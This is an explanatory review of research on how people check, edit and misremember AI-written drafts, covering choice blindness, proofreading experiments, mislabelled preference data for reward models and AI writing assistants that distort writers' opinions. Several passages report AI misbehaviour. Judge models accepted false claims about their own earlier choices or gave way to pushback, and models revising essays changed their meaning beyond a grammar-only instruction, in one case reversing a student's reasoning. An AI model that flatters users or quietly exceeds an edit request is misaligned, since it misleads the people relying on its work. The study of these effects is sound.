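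Repeatedly improving someone else's idea makes people more likely to claim it as their own. In earlier research by the same group, people who improved an idea twice claimed up to 13 times as many ideas as they otherwise would. Trying harder doesn't seem to help much. In *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005) offered students money to avoid claiming other people's ideas and found the same pattern. A person who revises a model's suggestion over several drafts is doing much the same thing as these students.

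### Would people know that they had forgotten?

A writer who doubts her memory can check the chat log, but participants felt only slightly less sure when AI had been involved, not nearly enough to match their drop in accuracy. Their accuracy in identifying the source of an idea fell from 92 per cent when they had worked alone to 38 per cent when the AI had the idea and they wrote the sentence, while their certainty fell only from 85 to 80 out of 100. When the AI had the idea and they wrote the sentence, they were no more certain when they were right than when they were wrong.

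At the end, participants estimated what share of their answers had been correct. They overestimated by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for sentences. These figures are relative, so someone who got 50 per cent right would typically have guessed 56 per cent for ideas and 53 per cent for sentences. Both figures average easy cases with hard ones and include the distractors, so they may understate overconfidence in the hard cases.

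Such forgetting makes even honest people's declarations of authorship unreliable. In the University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Zindulka calls it unrealistic to expect students to disclose from memory alone their use of AI in coursework.

### From misremembering to missing errors

Zindulka and colleagues suggest that people who mistake AI text for their own might treat a document as more reliable than it is, but they did not test this. For it to be true, people would also have to trust their own text more than the AI's, and check it less as a result.

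Forgetting may not explain why people miss errors, since many check a draft within minutes of receiving it, when they still know who wrote it. Forgetting is more likely with long documents, or when someone reuses old passages.

Forgetting a source can also make people more suspicious. In an experiment in *Coping with high advertising exposure*, participants who had forgotten where a statement came from tended to guess an advertisement rather than the more trustworthy source. The tendency to guess "AI" for forgotten sentences may be similar, and two of Zindulka and colleagues' participants said they chose the AI when unsure. A reviewer who does this might check a sentence more carefully when unsure who wrote it.

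People may also pay so little attention to whether a claim came from an AI that forgetting it makes little difference. In *Who—or What—Told You?*, Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026) showed 101 German speakers 84 trivia statements on mock-ups of six websites, three with AI-written content and three with human-written. In a surprise test soon afterwards, participants who had forgotten which website a statement came from had essentially no memory of whether that website's content was AI-written. But participants barely remembered the individual websites either, so they may have ignored sources altogether. They also only read the statements and did not help write them.

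Researchers could test this directly by planting errors in AI-written passages, waiting a week, and asking people to find the errors and say who wrote each passage. Even if people missed more errors in the passages they said they had written, poor memory could explain both mistakes, because someone who has forgotten a passage may also have forgotten the facts needed to correct it.

If misremembering does cause missed errors, it probably matters more for ideas than for wording. Participants were usually right about who had written a sentence, so the analyst would probably remember that the chatbot wrote the one containing the 14 per cent figure. But suppose she had also asked the chatbot why the northern region grew, and had put its answer, which wrongly credited a new distributor, in her own words. When she reuses the paragraph later, she may well remember the explanation as her own judgement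 and see no need to look for a source. A provenance display that highlighted only the chatbot's wording would not help, because it would show the sentence as hers.

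## Proofreading one's own text compared with someone else's

Writers often ask a colleague to read their work because they expect to miss their own mistakes. If familiarity with a text does make errors harder to see, and people can come to know an AI's draft as well as something they wrote, familiarity might explain some of the errors they miss in AI drafts. Psychologists have tested whether writers overlook their own errors by planting misprints in essays people had written and counting how many the writers caught. These experiments did not measure psychological ownership.

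The best-known result comes from two experiments that Daneman and Stainton published in 1993. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) describes them and reports an attempt to repeat them. Daneman and Stainton gave students 30 minutes to write a short essay on student life. About 20 minutes later, each student proofread an essay containing 24 planted errors. Ten students got their own essay, ten got another student's essay after reading a clean copy of it three times, and ten got another student's essay they had never seen. All of them knew the researchers had added errors. Half the errors were misspellings, and half were real words in the wrong place, such as "like" for "life".

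Burgoyne's comparisons imply that students caught about 17 of the 24 errors (70 per cent) in their own essays, 20 (83 per cent) in an unfamiliar essay and 22 (90 per cent) in a familiar essay by someone else. Familiarity apparently helped students find errors in someone else's essay but made it harder to find them in their own.

In the other experiment, with 20 students in each group, Daneman and Stainton had students wait two weeks before proofreading. After the delay, students did as well on their own essays as on a familiar essay by someone else. Daneman and Stainton concluded that writers miss errors because they know a fresh text too well, not because they wrote it. If so, the feeling of ownership probably doesn't cause the missed errors either, since the students presumably still thought of the essays as theirs by then.

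### Seeing what one expects to see

Earlier research had suggested that familiarity with a text helps people proofread it. In experiments by Levy in 1983, people who had already read a clean copy of a passage caught about 10 per cent more misspellings than people who had not, and they worked faster. *Proofreading familiar text* (Levy and Begin, 1984) removed a possible flaw in the design and again found that people caught errors faster and more accurately in familiar text. Later experiments by Levy and colleagues found the same for correctly spelled but wrong words, such as "sail" for "sale". A reader who already understands a passage has more attention for the individual words and can compare the text with what she remembers.

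Daneman and Stainton argued that too much familiarity with a text makes its errors harder to catch. A writer who has just finished an essay needs to see only an occasional word to remember the rest of the sentence, so she reads from memory instead of from the page. She may skip the word that contains the error, or look straight at it and see the word she expected.

This account is hard to test because it allows familiarity to help up to some point and hurt beyond it. If writers do better than strangers, researchers can say the writers knew the text well enough to benefit, and if they do worse, that they knew it too well. To rule out such after-the-fact explanations, researchers need a separate measure of how well people know the text.

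### Two experiments with eye tracking

Burgoyne followed the original design closely but tested more people and tracked their eye movements. If writers fill in text from memory, their eyes should stop on fewer words and make longer jumps between them.

In Burgoyne's first experiment, students typed an essay of about 500 words in 20 minutes. While they took a reading test, an experimenter corrected the mistakes in each essay and a program added 20 new ones. Then 33 students proofread their own essays and 30 proofread someone else's. In his second experiment, half of the 100 students spent five minutes memorising a clean copy of the essay they were about to proofread. Burgoyne hoped this would make writers overfamiliar with their own work.

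| Essay | Daneman and Stainton, after 20 minutes | Burgoyne, first experiment | Burgoyne, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | about 70% | 88.6% | 85.4% |
| Own, also memorised | not tested | not tested | 82.8% |
| Someone else's, unfamiliar | about 83% | 83.3% | 85.6% |
| Someone else's, studied beforehand | about 90% | not tested | 88.8% |

The two laboratories got very similar results when people proofread other people's essays, but different results when they proofread their own. In Burgoyne's first experiment, writers caught slightly more errors in their own essays than strangers did, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). Writers were significantly better at catching real words used in the wrong place, finding 89 per cent of them compared with 80 per cent for strangers.

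Eye tracking showed some of the skimming that Daneman and Stainton's account predicts. Writers' eyes stopped an average of 661 times, compared with 777 for people who hadn't written the text, and jumped farther between stops. Yet the writers caught no fewer errors, perhaps because they knew what each sentence should say and so needed fewer looks.

A week later, 48 of the students returned and switched, so that those who had proofread their own essays now proofread someone else's, and vice versa. This time writers caught 84.1 per cent of the errors and strangers 87.7 per cent, the reverse of the original finding. But each group's score changed by less than one point. The students who began with their own essays went from 88.6 per cent to 87.7 on someone else's, while the other group went from 83.3 per cent on someone else's to 84.1 on their own. The gap in both sessions may therefore have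 come from one group having better proofreaders, rather than from people's own essays becoming harder to proofread with time. The comparison is imperfect because some students dropped out.

Memorising had the effects that Burgoyne predicted, but they were weak. Students who memorised their own essays caught 6 percentage points fewer errors than students who memorised someone else's (p = 0.051), or about one error in 20. They also spent less time proofreading, 163 seconds against 197. But the difference between memorising's effects on the two kinds of essay was not significant (p = 0.19). Burgoyne also did not show that memorising made writers know their essays better. Writers who had not memorised their essays averaged 9.6 out of 10 on a recognition test, which left almost no room for improvement, and those who had memorised them averaged 9.8.

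When he pooled the four comparisons from his experiments, people proofread their own text 0.11 standard deviations worse than someone else's (95 per cent confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better). He calculated that a study would need 4,298 participants to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small. The loss could still be large enough to matter at work, since at the unfavourable end of the interval writers would miss a little over one extra error in 20.

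### How far to trust the original finding

The procedures differed in ways that could have affected the results. Daneman and Stainton's students wrote for ten minutes longer, while Burgoyne's worked on a computer and were told not to reread the essay as they proofread. Burgoyne suggests that his students may not have known their essays well enough to become overfamiliar, because he had told them to write quickly and not worry about quality. But he took that instruction from Daneman and Stainton's procedure, so it cannot explain the different results. Ten extra minutes of writing also seem unlikely to turn a 5-point advantage into a 13-point disadvantage.

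The original experiment's small size is a better explanation. With ten people in a group, a single student who caught 5 errors instead of 20 would lower the group's average by 6 points. A difference between two groups of ten also has to exceed about 0.9 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so a significant effect will look large even when the true effect is modest. Burgoyne puts the original effect at roughly one standard deviation, but its exact size is uncertain because Daneman and Stainton did not report the spread of their scores.

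People also did better with their own text in a different task. In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, 36 people searched for a target letter in an essay they had written and in one by a stranger. They overlooked the letter less often in their own essay. Searching for a letter differs from searching for a mistake, but if people had been filling in their own text from memory, they should have overlooked more letters in it.

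Writing a text may make people somewhat worse at finding errors in it, particularly if they have revised it until they know it by heart, but it would be unwise to assume that the effect is large.

These experiments also miss much of the possible effect of ownership. The students knew that someone else had planted the errors, so they could report one without admitting a mistake of their own, which removes most of the reason for self-justification. Burgoyne also analysed only the share of errors that people caught, not how often they flagged correct words, so his results cannot separate people's ability to detect errors (sensitivity) from their willingness to flag words (criterion).

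### Someone who edits an AI draft

People who edit an AI draft probably fall between the writers and the strangers in these experiments. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), most participants said they used the AI for a first draft or structure and then refined it. One described the approach as "Get a very strong baseline and then edit that manually". Their finished texts stayed close to what the model had written. Someone who works this way probably knows the sentences less well than a writer would, since she did not compose most of them, but she has read them all and changed some, so she knows them better than a stranger.

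On Daneman and Stainton's account, an editor should have an advantage, because they are most like the students who had read someone else's essay three times, and those students caught the most errors. But the students had read a copy without errors, so when "like" later replaced "life", they could compare it with the right word in memory.

The analyst in the earlier example has no such memory of the draft. The figure was already 14 per cent in the first version she read, and it stayed the same in every later version. Rereading the page can only make the wrong figure more familiar. She has to know the spreadsheet to notice the error, so spending an hour on it may help her more than spending that hour on the draft.

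A person who gives a model her own notes may also read the draft quickly, because it paraphrases something she already knows. Burgoyne cites an experiment by Raney, Therriault and Minkoff in which people read an essay and then a paraphrase of it. They spent 33.5 seconds on passages of the original and 28.4 seconds on passages of the paraphrase. Someone who skims a draft of her own notes could miss a change of meaning, even though every sentence is new to her.

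The analyst's knowledge of the draft will also be uneven, because she rewrote the opening herself but only read the sentence about the northern region. A single score for how well she checks "her" text would average over that difference.

The errors in AI drafts also differ from those in Burgoyne's experiments, where the experimenters made sure that each planted word made no sense in its sentence. Language models seldom misspell words, and a wrong figure in a fluent sentence still makes sense. In Burgoyne's second experiment, people caught 88 per cent of misspellings but only 83 per cent of real words in the wrong place. Errors that make sense in their sentences are probably even harder to catch, because a reader can find them only by checking the claim.

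### Errors of meaning in AI-generated passages

Flores Cruz (2026), in *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text*, tested something closer to this kind of checking. Participants read AI-generated explanatory passages that contained internal or external inconsistencies. Reading researchers generally call an inconsistency internal when a statement contradicts the rest of the passage, and external when it contradicts what the reader already knows.

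In the first experiment, Flores Cruz told some participants that a human had written the passage, told others that an AI had, and did not name an author for the rest. The label had no significant effect on hit rate, sensitivity or response bias (the criterion). People apparently did not become more suspicious when told that an AI had written the text. This weakens the case that people who forget an AI wrote a passage will check it less. However, a non-significant result does not prove that labels have no effect, and no participants were told that the text was their own.

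In exploratory analyses, people with better reading comprehension and working memory found more inconsistencies. In Burgoyne's experiments, neither ability reliably predicted how many misprints people caught overall. Finding inconsistencies and catching misprints seem to require different skills, which is another reason to be cautious about applying proofreading results to factual errors in AI drafts.

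In the second experiment, Flores Cruz presented the text at 100, 300 or 600 words a minute. People caught more inconsistencies at 100 words a minute than at 600. They were also more willing to object, but their sensitivity (their ability to tell inconsistencies from consistent text) did not change, so the extra hits came with more false alarms. Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improved detection, which is true only in the sense that people caught more inconsistencies.

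For example, if a reader with a sensitivity of 1.5 lowered their criterion from 0.5 to 0, the formulas for the two measures imply that hits would rise from 60 to 77 per cent and false alarms from 11 to 23 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much slowing people down might help. The experiment set the reader's pace, whereas people reviewing a draft at work can usually skim it as fast as they like.

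### Testing ownership directly

A search of preprints and PubMed, a database of medical research, found no experiment that varied whether an AI-drafted text was the reader's own and then counted the errors caught. One may exist elsewhere, but the closest studies found each lack part of this design. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) had people edit AI drafts to suit their own style and measured how closely the results resembled the participants' own writing, but not whether they contained mistakes. Rismani and colleagues measured both feelings of ownership and accepted errors, but did not experimentally vary ownership.

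*Who Owns the Text?* shows that researchers can change how much writers feel a text is their own. AI assistance lowered this sense of ownership by 1.03 points when the tool gave generic suggestions and by 0.85 when it coached writers in a persona, while personalising the assistant raised it by 0.43. Researchers could easily add planted errors to this design, but the results would be hard to interpret because personalising the assistant may also change the text it produces or make writers trust it more.

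A better-controlled experiment would have each report checked by both the person who directed it and someone who did not. Two participants could each direct a model to write a report from the same spreadsheet, with the same kinds of factual error planted in both reports from the start. After reading both reports the same number of times, each participant would check them against the spreadsheet. The researchers would count errors caught and false alarms, and ask participants how much each report felt like their own.

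Even then, people would know more about the report they had directed. To separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of ownership, researchers would have to mislead some participants about which report was theirs, as other researchers have done with people's own arguments.

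## Experiments that swap whose argument or choice it was

Psychologists have misled people about which choices and arguments were their own, using a method that began as a card trick with photographs. They have not used it on drafts that people edited with AI. In the experiments described here, they also did not ask people how strongly they felt that a choice or argument was theirs.

### Choice blindness

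Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a hidden card to hand them the photograph they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it.

People objected at once to only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent). Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, the figure was at most 26 per cent. Their explanations of choices they had not made were as confident, detailed and emotional as those of their real choices. Some people named features that only the substitute had, which cannot have been why they made the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the substitute looked solemn.

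Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. When they described such an experiment to the people who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted the swap. Reviewers may be just as overconfident about what they would notice. But the researchers had no doubt that most participants would have spotted the swaps if asked to look for them, and reviewers usually know they are supposed to look for mistakes.

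### Noticing without saying so

Some of these people may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. In their computer version of the experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and the computer swapped eight of each person's choices. An eye tracker measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised.

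Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later revealed the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants picked out 84 per cent of the swaps, including 83 per cent of those they had not objected to. They rarely picked an unswapped pair. Their pupils had also widened at swaps they did not mention. Many said they had assumed they pressed the wrong key, or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten people who never objected said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen.

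The evidence is weaker for faces. In a second experiment, 23 people chose between black-and-white portraits like those in the 2005 study, and later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. The participants' pupils had widened in this experiment too. Grassi and colleagues point out that unfamiliar faces are hard to remember, so people may have noticed these swaps and then forgotten them.

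Another experiment suggests that people often still remember their original answer. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then showed them some of their ratings altered by three points. People let about 41 per cent of the alterations pass. When the researchers asked them to recall their original ratings, they gave the altered figure only 3 per cent of the time.

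If people notice a swap but say nothing, they are sensitive enough to detect it, but their criterion for reporting it is too high. Similarly, someone reviewing a draft might see an odd figure but say nothing because she assumes she has misunderstood it. A general warning may not be enough to make people speak up. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of eyewitnesses, warnings helped people detect swapped choices sooner but did not increase the number they detected.

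### One's own argument under someone else's name

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, turned the trick around by presenting people's own arguments as someone else's. Their first experiment had four steps:

1. An online group of 237 people solved five short logic problems, choosing from five possible answers to each and writing an argument for their choice.
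2. They saw the problems again, each with a reminder of their own answer and a different answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.
3. On one problem, the researchers swapped the two. They presented the person's own answer and argument as the other participant's, and told the person that she had given a different answer. This was the right answer if she had been wrong, and a common wrong answer if she had been right.
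4. At the end, the researchers described the trick and asked who had noticed it. They left anyone who said yes out of the main analysis.

Of the 108 people who had not noticed the swap, 56 per cent rejected their own argument and kept the answer falsely attributed to them. They rejected 66 per cent of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41 per cent of those for right ones, so the share with the right answer rose from 41 to 62 per cent.

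People might have improved simply because they saw the problem twice, so in a second experiment Trouche and colleagues had 174 other people give a quick answer, then write an argument for it and change the answer if they wished. The researchers then made the swap. Among the 86 people who did not notice the swap, 58 per cent rejected their own argument.

The table compares how these 86 people treated their answers to the swapped problem at the two stages. Giving up a wrong answer counts as a hit, and giving up a right answer counts as a false alarm. The last two columns show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published percentages.

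| Stage | Wrong answers given up | Right answers given up | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an argument for their own answer | 20% | 24% | −0.13 | 0.78 |
| Judging the same argument as someone else's | 69% | 43% | 0.68 | −0.17 |

While writing their arguments, people seldom gave up an answer, and they were no more likely to give up a wrong one than a right one. The slightly negative d′ could easily be chance. When they thought the argument was someone else's, they objected far more readily and were better at telling good arguments from bad. If ownership caused the whole difference, it would make people both less able to see a fault and less willing to act on it.

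There are reasons to doubt that it did. In a *Discover* magazine blog post also titled *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Neuroskeptic (2015) pointed out that about half the participants had noticed the trick (53 per cent in the first experiment and 46 per cent in the second), and that they tended to have done well on the problems. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of those with the right answer noticed, compared with 30 per cent of those with a wrong one. Those who missed the trick may not have been paying much attention.

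Inattention could explain why people failed to recognise their own arguments, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often. The researchers probably also excluded many people who had been fooled. In the first experiment, only 32 per cent of those who said they had noticed the swap could identify the swapped problem, and a random guess would have been right 20 per cent of the time. Even so, the results apply mainly to weaker reasoners.

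The swap also changed which answer participants believed they had given, so they were judging an argument they disagreed with. They could reject it by keeping the answer attributed to them, whereas rejecting an answer at the writing stage meant changing it. Someone who never changed an answer would therefore seem uncritical when writing and severe when judging the swapped argument. This could explain much of the shift in the criterion. It would not explain why people became more selective, but the swap also showed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong, and some may have recognised it without studying the argument.

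Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017), in *The SPOT Effect*, came closer to changing ownership alone. They gave people a theory and then several pieces of evidence, and repeatedly described the theory as either the participant's own or not. People thought the theory more likely to be true when it was described as theirs, although they had done nothing to produce it. The effect was small, ranging from 0.23 to 0.34 standard deviations across three experiments, according to a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016).

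Disagreement therefore probably accounts for a good deal of the much larger changes that Trouche and colleagues found. If so, the analyst with the sales summary would gain little by pretending that a stranger had written it. Studying the spreadsheet first might help more, because she would then already have a different answer in mind when she read the 14 per cent figure.

### Swapped preferences in AI training

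Preference labelling, in which people choose the better of two answers, is one of the main ways developers train a language model's behaviour. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether labellers would notice if someone swapped their choices.

The 50 participants, recruited online, each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. After some of the choices, they saw the chosen answer by itself on a new page and were asked why they had chosen it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9 per cent), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

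Wu sorted the written reasons by which answer they referred to:

| What the person wrote | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted only the substitute | 42 | 21% |
| Reasons that fitted only the answer they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

One pair of answers explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. A participant chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The substitute, which the participant had rejected moments before, stated that Lucifer *is* a planet, and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant defended this answer despite its factual error, praising it for giving "specific and accurate information" and repeating the claim about brightness.

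Such clear cases were a minority, and the 91 per cent exaggerates how many people the swap fooled. Those who gave reasons from their original choice evidently remembered it. They may have written from memory without reading the new page, or noticed the swap and said nothing. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu also counted a swap as detected only if the person said that they had not chosen that answer. People who only criticised the substitute counted as having missed the swap, although a reviewer should criticise a bad answer.

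Many participants may also have had no strong preference to begin with. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Wu acknowledges that the sample was small and that professional labelling platforms often keep both answers in view, which would make a swap much easier to spot. Labellers also don't normally have to write reasons.

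The website recorded each person's click before it swapped the answers, so choice blindness did not produce wrong labels. But people may fail to notice when something else has made the labels wrong. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used set of training data. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, and it was found only through manual inspection, months after the data's release. A developer who asks labellers to confirm their recorded choices should therefore show them both answers again, not just the supposed winner.

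### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Developers use the labels to train a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The reward model learns to score chosen answers above rejected ones, using this formula:

chance that people choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The difference between the two scores is called the reward margin. Suppose people choose A in 90 out of 100 comparisons of the same kind. The margin that fits these choices is ln(90 ÷ 10), or about 2.2. Now suppose an error flips a random 20 per cent of the labels. On average, 18 of the 90 labels for A switch to B and 2 of the 10 for B switch to A, leaving 74 for A and 26 for B. The fitted margin is then ln(74 ÷ 26), or about 1.05.

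The margin has fallen by half, but A still scores higher than B. Developers usually check a reward model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the margin, so it would not change in this example.

Wu found much the same pattern by flipping labels in a public dataset of about 160,000 pairs. The margin halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong in a reward model with 86 million parameters, and when about 33 per cent were wrong in one with 2 billion. The smaller model's accuracy fell by only 2.5 percentage points with 20 per cent of the labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30 per cent. It fell to chance only when half the labels were wrong.

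A smaller margin gives the language model a weaker signal to learn from, and irrelevant features can have more influence. As Wu flipped more labels, the smaller model's scores depended more on answer length. Wu also had reward models choose the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and used the model trained on unflipped labels to judge their choices. A model trained with half its labels flipped chose no better than chance. Yet the scores it gave its own choices kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the selection was working.

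Which labels are wrong also matters. Flipping the labels on the 30 per cent of pairs that were the closest calls removed nearly all of the signal, while flipping the 30 per cent with the clearest winners left most of it. People also seem least likely to object to a swap when the choice was close. In Grassi and colleagues' experiment with faces, participants reported fewer swaps when the two faces were similarly attractive or when they had been unsure of their choice.

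None of this shows how many real labels are wrong. Wu estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the labels in the dataset were unreliable before any were flipped. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that leaving out the most inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Developers could therefore learn more by giving labellers some pairs twice than by checking accuracy alone.

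AI judges, like people, sometimes accept a choice they didn't make. Wu had 15 models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, choose between answers and then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false statement, while the other six accepted it between 4 and 33 per cent of the time. Some models apparently relied on their written reasons to correct it. When Wu had the models give only their choice, without reasons, the share of false statements that DeepSeek-R1 accepted rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

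Open disagreement swayed the models much more easily. When Wu described their choice correctly but told them the other answer was much better and they should reconsider, the typical model gave way 91 per cent of the time. These models are no longer the most capable, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Changes to a person's own words

In these experiments, people were wrong about who had made an argument or what they had chosen. Someone who edits an AI draft usually knows that a model wrote it, and if she comes to see it as her own, it is because she worked on it. The experiments therefore support the idea that people judge a claim more leniently when they think it is their own, but they don't show that editing a draft makes people more lenient toward it.

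An experiment with witness statements comes closer, because people reread text they had written themselves. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017), in *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, showed students a short film of an assault and had them type an account of it. The researchers then secretly altered up to four details, such as changing where the attacker pushed the victim from into a bus stop to onto the ground. Later, the students reread the altered statement and answered questions about it.

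| Delay before rereading | Changes noticed during the interview | Including those reported afterwards | The same, for three details altered in every experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 74% | 89% | 90% |
| 48 hours | 75% | 88% | 84% |
| One month | 37% | 54% | 69% |

The last column, calculated from the published results for each detail, shows a smaller decline than the column before it. For the one-month experiment, the researchers replaced a change that most people had caught with one about whether two bystanders rode or walked away, which only 2 of 20 people caught. Forgetting therefore explains only part of the fall from 88 to 54 per cent. Across all three experiments, the students wrongly suspected only 23 unaltered details, so they were not simply objecting to everything.

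These results are most relevant when someone asks a model to polish her own writing. If the analyst had written "4 per cent" and the chatbot had changed it to 14, she would remember the original figure and might well notice the change if she reread the page that afternoon. But in interviews held within two days, the students missed about a quarter of the changes, even though the interviewer asked them about each altered detail in turn. Someone rereading a polished page without such questions would probably miss more.

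## Writers who edit and approve AI drafts

People who review AI drafts at work usually know that a model wrote them, and they can change anything before approving them. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested what people do with that freedom. In their main study, in June and July 2025, 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory.

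For each proposition, the writers rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of 100 words or more. Then Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o generated another paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the writer's own paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then to choose the version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

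Writers changed only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, and most of the changes were slight. They preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of cases and their own in 16 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. In just over half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. They had already written their own paragraphs, so convenience probably doesn't explain the preference, though it could explain why they edited so little.

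Röttger and colleagues did not plant errors or ask writers how much the paragraphs felt like their own. But the writers' task was to make the text reflect their opinions, so a paragraph that misstated a writer's opinion contained a fault the writer was supposed to fix.

### How the approved paragraphs came across

Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved, with about ten readers per paragraph. The main comparison left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, since the writers would presumably not have sent those. The researchers also asked the writers how acceptable they would find various changes, on a scale where 50 was neutral.

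| Change in how the text or writer came across | Size of the change with AI (0–100 scale) | How acceptable writers found such a change (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also seemed more confident (+7.8), more optimistic (+9.6), slightly less angry (−3.7) and better educated when they used AI. The three models changed readers' impressions in similar ways.

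Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions because their baseline is the writer's own paragraph. That paragraph could itself be misleading, since someone with firm views might express them timidly. So the researchers also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves, and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

The changes were about half as large when the model worked from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons. So part of the distortion probably came from the model filling in what the writer had not supplied. But models can also change a complete text more than the writer asked. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, and found changes in meaning even when the models were told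 to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for such cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. A student who skimmed the correction might miss this reversal, because the new sentence resembles the original and appears in the same place.

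The distortions in Röttger and colleagues' study also affected what readers did. In a game with real money, 802 new readers entrusted 1.56p more of a 20p stake to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs than to writers of unassisted ones. The difference was 0.58p for the paragraphs that AI had altered least and 2.49p for those it had altered most.

### Warnings, instructions and a choice of drafts

Röttger and colleagues then tested warnings in a second study with 669 new writers. Most saw a pop-up notice that they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing a version. One notice mentioned changes that writers tend to dislike, for example that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". Another mentioned changes they tend to welcome, and a third mentioned both. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited or how often they preferred the AI version.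 But each group had only about 170 writers and 500 paragraphs, so the study could easily have missed a rise of five percentage points in editing.

In a third study, with 769 writers, researchers tried to change the drafts instead. They first added 113 words to the model's prompt, explaining that AI makes people seem more extreme and telling the model to preserve the writer's stance. The model worked only from lists of reasons, which had produced some of the largest distortions. AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the added words and 6.2 points more extreme with them, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute similarly found that models changed the direction of social media posts on contested topics even when told to preserve the meaning.

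The other approach, called reranking, had the model write ten versions and picked the one that a formula predicted would distort the writer's stance least. The researchers trained two further models on the ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place a finished paragraph, from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly for it). The other predicted from the writer's list of reasons where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. For each version, the program calculated:

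added extremity = |predicted stance of the AI version − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own text − 50|

The program then multiplied the size of the result by 0.688 if the AI version was more extreme than the writer's text and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, and chose the version with the lowest penalty. The weights are the shares of writers in the main study who objected to each kind of change. Suppose a writer's own text would score 70 for extremity. A version that scores 80 is 10 points more extreme, so its penalty is 6.9. A version that scores 58 is 12 points more moderate, but its penalty is only 5.4, so the program would choose it.

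Reranking cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but it also cut the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version from 58.9 to 48.8 per cent. The chosen paragraphs added about 27 per cent less confidence and clarity than ordinary AI paragraphs. Readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find that writer confident and clear, so selecting against extremity also removed some of the confidence and clarity. Röttger and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to offer an assistant that people like less.

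### Did writers miss the changes or accept them?

People approved paragraphs that made them seem more extreme than they wanted. They may not have noticed the exaggeration, which would mean their sensitivity was low. Or they may have noticed it but accepted it because the paragraph was clearer than their own, which would mean their criterion for objecting was high.

Röttger and colleagues favour the second explanation, mainly because the warnings failed. They reason that if people hadn't known about the distortion, telling them about it should have led them to edit more. But the warnings described what AI tends to do and left people to judge whether their own paragraph was distorted, so a writer could believe the warning and still think the paragraph was fine.

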